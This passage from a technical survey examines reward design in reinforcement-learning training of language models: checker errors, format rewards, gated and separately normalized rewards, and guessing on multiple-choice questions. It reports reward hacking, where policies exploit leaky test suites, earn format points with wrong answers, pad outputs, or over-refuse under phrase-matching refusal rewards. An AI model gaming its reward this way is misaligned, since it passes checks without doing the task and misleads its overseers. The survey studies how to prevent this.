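With the correction, an accepted response counts as +1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67 for the judge with J = 0.502. Averaged over the judge's random errors, a correct response counts as exactly 1 and a wrong one as exactly 0. The values for accepted and rejected responses are 1/J apart, so a small J gives each verdict a large weight and makes the updates noisy. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

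Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the added false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, corrections by the same team gained 1.2–2.8 points over the rules alone. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of learned reward models from labeled responses and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

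These corrections assume that the checker's errors depend only, or almost only, on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang tried one correction on reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, and it failed even with the true error rates. None of the work in Gupta and Joshi's survey had tested a correction on false positives that the policy can exploit. The rate of these false positives changes as the policy learns, so an estimate made at the start would soon be wrong.

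Occasionally using a reliable checker can limit the damage from such exploits. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with the exact one. Where the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the exact one once every 10 steps allowed most of the missing improvement to happen, but later. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker every other step. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If the exact check is expensive, using it for half the training steps may cost more than fixing the faulty one.

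Zhu and Kang found that verifying the labels again was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. Repair can take little effort when the errors are concentrated. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 16 sampled programs per problem were enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. Another project described by Gupta and Joshi repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

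## What a required format gains and what it costs in accuracy

A checker sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because it cannot find the answer in the response. A required format prevents these errors by fixing where the answer goes. It also separates the reasoning from the answer, so a program can show users only the answer and researchers can study the reasoning. The format matters even more when a model uses software tools, because a tool cannot run a request it cannot parse.

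The drawback of a required format is that a model may solve a problem but lose reward because of its answer's layout, or follow the layout but reason less well. Experimental results differ on how large these effects are, partly because developers have enforced formats in very different ways.

### When a correct answer scores below a wrong one

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training base models on mathematics problems: an accuracy reward that accepted any format, and the same reward with a score of −1 for any response that broke a format rule, such as a rule that the final answer must be in a box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. With the accuracy reward alone, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the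 start, but when trained with the penalty it later lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

According to the paper, this happens because many base models follow formats poorly at first, so the penalty falls on correct attempts. The table illustrates this with an invented group of eight responses, giving their GRPO advantages under three rules: one that accepts a correct answer in any layout, one that gives 1 to a correct answer in the required layout and 0 to everything else, and the rule with the −1 penalty.

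| Response | Number in group | Any layout accepted | Layout needed for the reward | Penalty of −1 for wrong layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, required layout | 1 | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Correct, other layout | 2 | +1.29 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, required layout | 3 | −0.77 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong, other layout | 2 | −0.77 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

With the penalty, the update makes boxed wrong answers more probable and unboxed correct answers less probable. The effect is strongest when few responses have a box. If only one of the eight responses has a box and its answer is wrong, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, while every correct response without a box gets −0.38.

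This cannot fully explain Qwen's decline, since that model already used the format. The penalty may have favored ending attempts early, because a long attempt that hits the length limit before boxing an answer would score −1, while a short one with a wrong boxed answer would score 0. This is a conjecture, but it fits the drop in response length.

### Learning the layout from the accuracy reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no format reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters with an accuracy reward that checked only the text between the answer tags. The models learned to use this format early in training. The team concluded that a more complicated reward was unnecessary and might give the policy something to exploit.

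However, an accuracy reward that checks only the answer inside the tags already requires the layout. This is the middle rule in the table, which discourages correct answers in other layouts but never gives a wrong answer a higher reward for its layout.

The setup also made the layout easy to learn. The prompt described the tags, repeated the instruction about the answer tags just before the question and ended with an opening think tag, so every response began inside the reasoning section. With this prompt, the base model often produced the right layout even before training. Sampling 64 responses to each problem made it more likely that at least one was both correct and in the right layout.

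A model that rarely uses the tags would learn much more slowly. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time and uses the tags 5% of the time, independently of whether it is right. Only 1% of its responses then earn the reward, and about 8% of groups of eight contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses. That share would rise to 83% if the checker accepted answers in any layout.

### Formats that tools and later steps depend on

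The case for a separate format reward is stronger when software has to act on the output. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to complete tasks in simulated applications, such as online shops, by calling tools that read and change a database. At every step, a program checked that the tool existed and that its arguments were valid JSON (a text format for labeled data) and matched the tool's schema, which specifies the fields it accepts. The model also had to write reasoning in think tags and list the available tools exactly once, at the start. Breaking any of these rules ended the attempt with a reward of −1. Otherwise, a completed task earned 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and a failure 0.

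With the format reward, format errors quickly fell to a low level. Without it, the share of format errors was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion leveled off below 40%. The reward also cut the average time per attempt by about 27%. A similar penalty made Llama collapse, but here a malformed call could not have completed the task anyway. These Qwen3 models could also already reason and call tools, so they had far less to learn about the format.

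The rules went beyond what the tools required, because a model that took several turns had to make at least one successful call besides listing the tools, even if no tool suited the request. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on a test of whether models avoid inventing unsuitable calls, although its overall score on the benchmark that includes this test rose from 53.8% to 65.9%. Wang and colleagues think the format reward probably caused the drop, because it encourages tool use and penalizes refusals. The scores of the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models hardly changed on this test, so the side effect was not consistent across model sizes.

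Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *SSRL* (2025) uses the format to organize a search that takes place entirely inside the model's response. The model reasons about a factual question, writes a search query, writes the results from memory and repeats these steps until it can answer, putting each part in its own tags. The format reward was small, since a correct answer in the wrong layout still earned 0.9 and a wrong answer in the right layout earned 0.1. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did better on all six benchmarks when trained with the format reward than without it.

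The tags also let real search results replace the invented ones without retraining. Allowing up to three real searches raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 35.2% to 41.9% but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 43.1% to 35.5%, so a compatible layout doesn't guarantee that a model can use the new information well.

### Deciding how strict to be

The projects differed in how often the starting model followed the format, how much the prompt helped and whether anything besides the checker used the format. They also differed in their models, tasks and algorithms, so they do not show how much each factor contributed. A developer can measure the first two factors before training by sampling a few hundred responses with the actual prompt and counting how many are correct, follow the format, or both.

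If most correct responses already follow the format, reading answers only from the tags rejects few correct answers and makes the checker simpler. If many correct responses don't follow it, the checker should accept other layouts at first, as long as it can still identify one final answer. Changing the prompt may also help. Zeng and colleagues found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly, so they used simpler prompts for several of these models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

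Another option is to teach the format by imitation before reinforcement learning begins, but this can also limit what the model learns later. When Zeng and colleagues first trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on short worked solutions, it started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but finished with lower accuracy. The drop in final accuracy was larger after 500 steps of imitation than after 100. They suggest that examples with longer reasoning might do less harm.

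For tool calls, strict format rules make sense from the start, but each rule should correspond to a real failure. A call with a missing field is a failure, but a polite refusal when no tool applies and a correct call without written reasoning are not. The size of the format reward and whether wrong answers can earn it are separate choices, which determine how easily a policy can exploit the reward.

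### The answer template changes the measured score

A model's score can depend on the template even when no training is involved. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the same problems with two templates, one asking for the answer in a box and the other for think and answer tags.

| Model | GSM8K, box | GSM8K, tags | OlympiadBench, box | OlympiadBench, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
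| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.8% | 66.5% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 85.3% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% | 73.6% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 93.8% | 43.2% | 50.4% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the Qwen2.5 models' drop in accuracy on GSM8K to their earlier training, which made heavy use of boxed answers. Qwen3 was built to reason before answering, which may be why the tags suit it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the Qwen2.5 models reasoned worse with the tags or gave correct answers that the checker could not find.

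These differences can distort comparisons between papers. The smallest model's developers reported 73.2% on GSM8K with boxes. After GRPO training on a different set of mathematics problems, it scored 47.4% with tags, an apparent loss of about 26 points. About 7 of those points came from the template, and the rest from training on problems unlike those in the test. Comparisons can also overstate gains when the base model does badly with a template that the trained model has learned, because part of the improvement is in layout rather than mathematics. Researchers should therefore test both models with both templates.

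### JSON and other structured output

Required tags don't restrict how the model reasons, but many applications impose much stricter formats, such as a whole response in JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions could hinder reasoning, particularly a JSON mode that forces valid output, although the same restrictions could improve classification. Looser restrictions generally worked better for reasoning. Parsing failures were not the main cause of the differences.

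Much of the later work looked for the cause in *constrained decoding*, the method behind such modes. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. This can lead to responses that the model would seldom have written freely. Suppose a model starts 90% of its responses with token A and 10% with token B, and only a tenth of the responses starting with A fit the format, while all of those starting with B do. When the model writes freely, 47% of its valid responses start with A. With constrained decoding, 90% do, because the format allows both first tokens and the software does not account for how often each one leads to a valid response.

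*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. The study gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for responses in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. To measure reasoning rather than compliance, it also looked for answers in malformed responses and used a judge model to compare mathematical answers with the references. On average, the six open-weight models got 61.5% right in free form, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not recover the lost accuracy.

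One likely reason is that the format changes how much reasoning the model writes. Structured responses were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, whether it grew or shrank. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. But on the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher with the second call than in free form alone, so that call must have done more than change the layout.

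Letting the model think privately before writing the structured response nearly eliminated the accuracy loss on reasoning tasks. It helped significantly in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. The usual think-then-answer layout also separates reasoning from presentation, so it may not lose accuracy the way reasoning inside JSON fields does.

The cost also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. An older model in the same series had no such drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered JSON but did not carry over to other formats.

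More recently, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that enforcement consistently improved results when the prompt, the enforced format and the evaluation all agreed. Like the earlier studies, it found that reasoning inside JSON could do worse than free-form reasoning. Its positive result for enforcement seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, but the two can be reconciled by how they treat malformed answers. For any valid response x,

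P(x with enforcement) = P(x without enforcement) / (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ)

where vₜ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at step t. No v is greater than 1, so every valid response becomes at least as probable as before. If malformed answers count as wrong, enforcement therefore cannot lower expected accuracy for a given prompt.

That guarantee no longer holds under lenient scoring, which also credits correct answers in malformed responses. Suppose that without enforcement, 50 of 100 responses are correct and valid, and another 20 are correct but malformed. With enforcement, all 100 are valid and 62 are correct. The score rises from 50 to 62 under strict scoring but falls from 70 to 62 under lenient scoring. Strict scoring is appropriate if the application would reject malformed output, and lenient scoring is appropriate if the goal is to measure how well the model reasons.

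### Compulsory reasoning in image tasks

Training recipes for image tasks often copy the think tags used in mathematics, even when the answer is only a class name or the coordinates of a bounding box. The format reward then requires the model to write out its reasoning. This could help with counting or comparing objects, where the model can record intermediate results. It may do little for identifying a bird, and a mistaken description could lead the model to the wrong name.

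Results from text tasks are mixed. On logic puzzles, 16% of one OLMo model's free-form responses were guesses with no reasoning, and Lee and colleagues found that requiring a reasoning field prevented them. On factual questions, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3's thinking mode used more tokens without improving the results, unlike what others had seen in mathematics. The improvement in classification under restrictive formats also suggests that some tasks benefit from a short, direct answer. None of these experiments used images, so they don't establish whether required reasoning helps vision models.

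A direct test would train two policies from the same vision model with the same images and answer checker. One would have to reason before answering, and the other would give only the answer. Accuracy should be reported by task, since an average could hide a gain in counting and a loss in recognition. A third policy could be allowed to leave its reasoning section empty, which would show whether it learns to reason only when reasoning helps. The policies should also be compared at equal compute, because the answer-only policy can train on many more responses in the same time.

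### Measuring the costs separately

A drop in accuracy after adding a format can come from malformed answers, worse reasoning or lost exploration during training. The first two can be measured without training, using the same model and problems. The developer needs three accuracies: free-form responses with lenient scoring, formatted responses with lenient scoring, and the same formatted responses with strict scoring. Lenient scoring accepts a correct final answer wherever it appears, and strict scoring accepts it only in the required place. Then

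total loss = (free-form − formatted, lenient) + (formatted, lenient − formatted, strict)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 70% without a required format. With the format, it is 66% if correct answers count in any layout and 60% if they count only in the required one. The total loss is 10 points, of which four come from worse answers and six from correct answers in the wrong layout. A better parser or constrained decoding can address the layout errors. Reducing the loss from worse answers requires a different prompt, or letting the model finish reasoning before it formats the answer.

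The lenient scoring needs its own check, in which people read a sample of the rejected responses from each format. Lee and colleagues found that their rules missed correct mathematical answers inside unfamiliar markup, which made the format look more harmful than it was. Repeating the free-form test is also useful because sampling alone changes some answers. In the same study, about a quarter of the correct free-form answers became wrong in a structured format. This was far more than the net loss, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

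Measuring lost exploration takes at least two training runs from the same base model, with the same prompt, problems and number of responses. One run accepts correct answers in any layout, and the other applies the format rule. During training, the developer records how many correct responses get a negative advantage because of their layout, and how many groups are mixed. Afterward, both models answer with and without the required format, under lenient scoring. If the model trained with the format rule does worse even in free form, the rule has affected what it learned, not just how it presents answers. Comparing pass@k as well as pass@1 shows whether it has stopped finding solutions that the other model still finds.

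Zeng and colleagues added the format requirement and the negative reward at the same time, so their comparison does not show whether a milder rule would have avoided the harm to the Llama model. A third run, in which a response in the wrong format earns 0 instead of −1, would show how much of the harm comes from the size of the penalty.

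## Combining the two rewards so that format alone does not pay

Developers usually combine the format reward with the accuracy reward by adding them. *As the Story Unfolds* (2026), which trains a model to identify the characters in a film, adds a format reward to the number of names that the model matches to the right person. Adding the rewards lets a policy earn points on problems it cannot solve, simply by following the format.

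With equal weights, a response earns 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the required layout, so a wrong answer in the required layout scores the same as a correct answer in another layout. The group of eight from the preceding section has one correct response in the required layout, two correct in another layout, three wrong in the required layout and two wrong in another. If the checker can read answers in any layout, GRPO gives the same advantage, +0.21, to the two correct responses in another layout and the three wrong responses in the required one.

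Reducing the format weight to 0.1 solves this for this group, but only because the group contains correct answers. The scores become 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the well-formed wrong responses get −0.69.

### Why a small weight does not stay small

Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four are well formed. With a format weight of 0.1, four responses score 0.1 and four score 0. The mean is 0.05 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result. If a fraction f of the wrong responses is well formed and the format weight is w, each well-formed response gets

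A = (w − wf) / (w√(f(1 − f))) = √((1 − f)/f)

The weight cancels out.

Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. At a success rate of 5%, they make up 66% of groups of eight. Negative scores don't prevent the effect either. In the replication mentioned earlier that gives +1 or −1 for format, a well-formed wrong answer totals −0.5 and a malformed, unreadable one −3. In a group with four of each, the well-formed answers again get an advantage of +1 and the malformed ones −1.

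These updates teach the layout, but they also reinforce whatever else the well-formed wrong responses have in common. If short guesses are well formed more often than long solutions, the policy learns to guess. Once every response follows the format, the format reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects the update. By then the policy may rarely try the methods that lead to correct answers.

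### High format scores with no correct answers

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) describes a common complaint in community threads that the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at exactly 0. Users ask whether this is a bug. Verma says it isn't, because the problems are too hard for the model and the layout is easy, so training raises the only reward the model can earn. This account is based on the threads and an illustrative graph, not a logged run, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would have risen without the format reward.

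*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) measures a similar case. After GRPO training, a half-billion-parameter model followed one structured template in 99.5% of its responses but gave no exactly matching answer on any of three datasets. With a template that asked only for the answer, compliance was 100% and 24–37% of the answers matched. The model could therefore answer some of the questions, but something about the structured version of the task prevented it from doing so.

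### When guessing is the safest way to earn points

A format reward can also discourage a method the task needs. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames and can request more by writing commands, such as one that returns frames from a chosen part of the video. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped using the commands. A malformed command could leave it with no reward, while an immediate answer, even a random guess, was easy to format.

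An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an immediate guess is always well formed and right 25% of the time. Requesting frames raises accuracy to 50%, but 40% of these attempts contain a malformed command and score 0. The table gives the average reward for each strategy. The last column gives the averages after practice has reduced malformed attempts to 5%.

| Strategy | Format and accuracy added | Accuracy only | Format paid only if correct | Added, after practice |
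|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Request frames | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.43 |

Guessing yields more reward whenever the format weight is above 0.125. GRPO lowers this threshold because when every answer in a group is wrong, the format reward has its full effect whatever its weight.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward and instead taught the model the command syntax before reinforcement learning, by having it imitate 2,392 examples. A malformed command still ended the attempt, which then earned no accuracy reward. They also tried a bonus for using commands. When every attempt could earn it, the model often repeated one simple command in a loop or wrote several in a single turn, and its reasoning turned into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct stopped this. The final model scored 46.8% on Video-Holmes, a test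 of reasoning about videos, up from 27.8% for the starting model, but that gain reflects the whole method and not just the reward.

A model can also exploit the wording of a format rule. Tang and colleagues tested two rules on a 104-billion-parameter model while developing Ring-Zero. The loose rule required only that the reasoning be inside think tags. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model added endless garbled text after the answer. The strict rule required responses to have closed tags around both the reasoning and the answer and to end immediately after the last tag. Only responses that ended properly received any credit, and the runaway growth stopped.

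The loose rule neither rewarded nor penalized the extra text. The training method probably encouraged longer responses, because it summed the loss over all tokens and so gave long responses more influence. A format rule should therefore specify where a response ends as well as what it contains.

### Vision models rewarded for the form of a response

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often vision models exploit rewards that are easy to check, and whether larger models or better rewards prevent it. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Before reinforcement learning, they trained each model to imitate 2,439 example responses and used the result as the baseline.

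The simplest reward detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky question, refusing earned +3 and answering −3. On a harmless question, answering earned +1.5 and refusing −1.5. The paper calls this reward "outcome-only", but it did not depend on whether the answer was correct. It subtracted 0.01 per word, so a six-word reply that ignored the image scored higher than a careful answer of 100 words. Because the stakes were higher on risky questions, refusing had the higher expected reward whenever the chance that a question was risky was above one third, leaving aside the adjustments for length and repetition.

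A second reward added points for words shared with a reference response. A third also added points for mentioning items from a list of what the image contained, and subtracted points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference response. The team then used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to classify whether each response was reward hacking, given the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response. The table shows the share of responses it flagged when the questions were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

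| Training reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus words shared with the reference | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus listed image contents | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models and the second reward both improved the responses, but many were still worse than the baseline's. The judge also scored each response against the baseline's on a scale from 0 to 10. With the simplest reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.98 points while its training reward rose. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were worse than the baseline's. The second reward reduced this to 26.4% and raised the average score at every size.

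Adding borderline questions raised the smallest model's share of flagged responses from 42.6% to 48.1%. For these questions, the simplest reward gave +2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering, regardless of what the image showed.

Rewarding the listed image contents increased the share of flagged responses at all four sizes. The team's explanation is that a response can name objects without using them to answer the question. The increases were only 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points on a test of 320 questions, or about 7 to 11 responses, so the fact that the share rose at every size is more convincing than any single difference.

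In an extreme test, one exact refusal sentence earned +5 and most other responses earned −1. Across three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the judge flagged 48–53% of responses after GRPO training. It flagged 67–68% after training with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. After DAPO training, it flagged 67.2% of responses from the smallest model and 45.5% from the largest. The algorithm affected how far the models exploited the reward, but none of the algorithms compensated for a bad reward.

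The clearest result about format comes from questions about charts. When Yao and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model with a reward for format alone, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Accuracy rose by 0.172 for each point of reward gained, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account. The judge's average score fell below the baseline. The small rise in accuracy is a reason to compare other rewards with format-only training.

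The study relies heavily on a model as its judge, which the team used instead of human annotators to evaluate hundreds of checkpoints. The judge belongs to the same family as the trained models and may share their biases, a limitation the team partly acknowledges. The team also instructed the judge to count any generic or irrelevant answer as hacking, whether or not the reward caused it.

To try to isolate the effect of training, the team also measures the share of flagged responses among those that earned a higher training reward than the baseline's response. In several settings, this share was higher than the share among all responses, which the team takes as proof that training created new failures. But the measure doesn't account for whether the baseline had failed on the same question. The drop in scores relative to the baseline is stronger evidence.

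In another chart experiment, using a judge to reward responses grounded in the image reduced the flagged share from 10.0% to 8.5%. The team concludes that visual evidence helps when the check is reliable. However, the same judge evaluated the result, so the policy may have learned what that judge accepts. The comparison with the listed image contents also involved a different task.

### Paying for format only when the answer is correct

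A *gated reward* removes the payment for well-formed wrong answers. If a is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for the required layout, then

added reward = a + wf
gated reward = a + waf

A stricter version multiplies the two rewards, a × f, so a correct answer in the wrong format also gets zero. If the checker reads only the text between the answer tags, and the format rule requires only those tags, a gated bonus has no effect, because rewards of 1.1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

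The table compares the rules on the group from the start of this section and on a group of eight wrong answers. The last column shows the results of normalizing accuracy and format separately before adding them.

| Response | Added, equal weights | Added, format weight 0.1 | Gated, format weight 0.1 | Separately normalized, format weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, required layout (1) | +1.88 | +1.43 | +1.42 | +1.39 |
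| Correct, other layout (2) | +0.21 | +1.21 | +1.22 | +1.19 |
| Wrong, required layout (3) | +0.21 | −0.69 | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, other layout (2) | −1.46 | −0.90 | −0.77 | −0.87 |
| All-wrong group, required layout (4) | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| All-wrong group, other layout (4) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

With a small weight, the rules hardly differ in the mixed group. They differ most when every answer is wrong.

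Verma tried gating on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The original reward summed a correctness score, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the length limit only delayed this to step 1,416.

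Verma then multiplied all the secondary terms by a gate that depends on the correctness score c, measured by word overlap with the reference answer:

gate = c / (1 + e^(−c))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect match. According to Verma, the gate stopped the exploitation. In a later comparison, a run without it did worse but did not collapse, so the added reward cannot have been the only cause of the original failure.

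Experiments with response length give more evidence on gating. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Like a format reward, the length reward is easy to earn without solving the problem. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

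When the team gave the length reward only for correct answers, GRPO's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses that missed the easier goal of staying within the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy improved only on this benchmark, which has the hardest problems, and fell by about a point on three of the other four. This restriction worked better with the team's own training method, where it raised accuracy on the same examination from 53.1% to 57.7%.

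Gating has the opposite weakness to adding, because it gives no signal about format when every answer in a group is wrong. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, the bonus still has no effect, since that response's advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1.1. The bonus can affect the update only if at least two responses are correct and their formats differ. At a success rate of 5%, only about 6% of groups of eight contain at least two correct responses. Verma's gate worked partly because word overlap gave many imperfect answers some credit.

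### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward within the group and then adds the advantages. Because GDPO applies the weights after normalization, a format weight of 0.1 gives ±0.1 instead of ±1 in the all-wrong group above. Tan and colleagues similarly separated a judge's score.

A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch to a standard deviation of 1, which can undo some of the protection. If every group in the batch is all wrong and half of each group is well formed, ±0.1 becomes ±1 again. If one group in ten also contains both right and wrong answers, ±0.1 becomes about ±0.3. The weight therefore works as intended only when enough groups contain both right and wrong answers.

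The main argument for GDPO is that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and one earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

Liu and colleagues also give the example of three responses that each satisfy exactly one of two rewards. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper states that GDPO does not. With equal weights, though, the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel out, so normalizing them separately still leaves correct answers in the wrong format tied with wrong answers in the right format. Unequal weights break the tie under either method.

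The tool-use experiment with GDPO used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs on a tool-calling benchmark.

| Training | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, correct format | 3B, accuracy | 3B, correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
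| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest but cover both goals. More surprisingly, the model completely failed to learn the format when the team removed the division by the standard deviation. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate a sum. When all responses are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small format differences. This effect rewards well-formed wrong answers, but it may also have taught the GDPO team's model the format.

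Other developers have begun to use GDPO, including for the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). Verma tried four versions of a similar method on the five-part search reward, and none did better than the gated reward. Verma argues that the five parts were too closely correlated for separate normalization to help. But one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against separate normalization.

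### Teaching the format first

A staged approach teaches the model the format first, then bases the reward mainly or entirely on correct answers. FrameThinker comes closest to this, with imitation as the first stage. In the invented example, practice with the commands made requesting frames the better strategy even with the added reward. Verma likewise recommends starting with imitation, partial credit or easier problems when a gate would otherwise block nearly every reward. But the Mistral experiment showed that imitation can also limit what the model learns later.

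A developer could also use a format reward in the first stage, then switch to a gated reward once nearly all responses comply. The switch should have little effect on training, because an added format reward no longer affects a group in which every response is well formed. The first stage should be short and use problems that the policy can sometimes solve, so that training does not reinforce well-formed guesses for hundreds of steps.

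The choice depends on how often responses follow the format and how many groups contain no correct answer, both of which the developer can measure before training. If most responses already comply, a gated reward or accuracy alone is enough. If few comply but many groups contain several correct answers, a gated reward can teach the format as long as the checker can parse answers in other layouts. If the policy rarely complies and rarely succeeds, it needs imitation or easier problems first, because an added format reward would teach it the layout but not how to find the answers.

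During training, developers should record accuracy and format rewards separately, since a total reward of 1 can come from either one. They should also track the number of tool calls, the response length and the accuracy of well-formed responses. In FrameThinker, a drop in commands gave early warning of a problem that a rising format score would have hidden.

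## Right answers reached by bad reasoning or shortcuts

Even a gated reward gives full credit to a correct answer that the reasoning does not support. If a careful derivation and a lucky guess in the same group reach the same final answer, GRPO gives them the same advantage. This is easy to see with multiple-choice questions, where anyone can calculate how often a guess succeeds.

### What guessing earns

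Suppose a policy answers questions with four options. On 40% of them it reasons soundly and always picks the right option. On the other 60% it guesses at random. Its average accuracy reward is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

Suppose a policy solves 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its average accuracy reward is 0.55, of which guesses supply 0.15, so 27% of the rewarded answers are guesses. With ten options, the average reward would be 0.46 and the share of guesses 13%. If the policy can rule out two of the four options on superficial grounds, half of its guesses succeed, and they make up 43% of the rewarded answers. Guessing carries no risk, since a wrong answer earns the same 0 as no answer.

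Training can discourage guessing even though lucky guesses earn the accuracy reward. Wen and colleagues proved that, in large groups of responses, those with sound reasoning get a positive advantage on average and those without it get a negative one, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Suppose 40% of the responses to a question reach the right answer by sound reasoning and the rest guess among four options. Each sound response then gets an advantage of +0.90, while guesses average −0.60, with +0.90 for a right guess and −1.11 for a wrong one.

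That protection disappears on questions where the policy can only guess. The average advantage of a guess is then zero, but about 90% of groups of eight still contain both right and wrong answers. Each of these groups reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before the right letter. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail when a model's bias produces correct answers for the wrong reasons.

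### Stronger distractors or open questions

Some developers, including the team behind Kimi k1.5, discard multiple-choice questions or convert them into open ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, asked whether better *distractors*, the wrong options, would work as well. In their model, flawed reasoning leads to the correct option with probability

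(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the policy's preference for the correct option when it isn't choosing at random. Multiplying this expression by the probability of flawed reasoning gives the rate of *spurious rewards*. In the four-option example, λ is 1 and the rate is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Adding options reduces only the random part, while making the wrong options more tempting reduces s.

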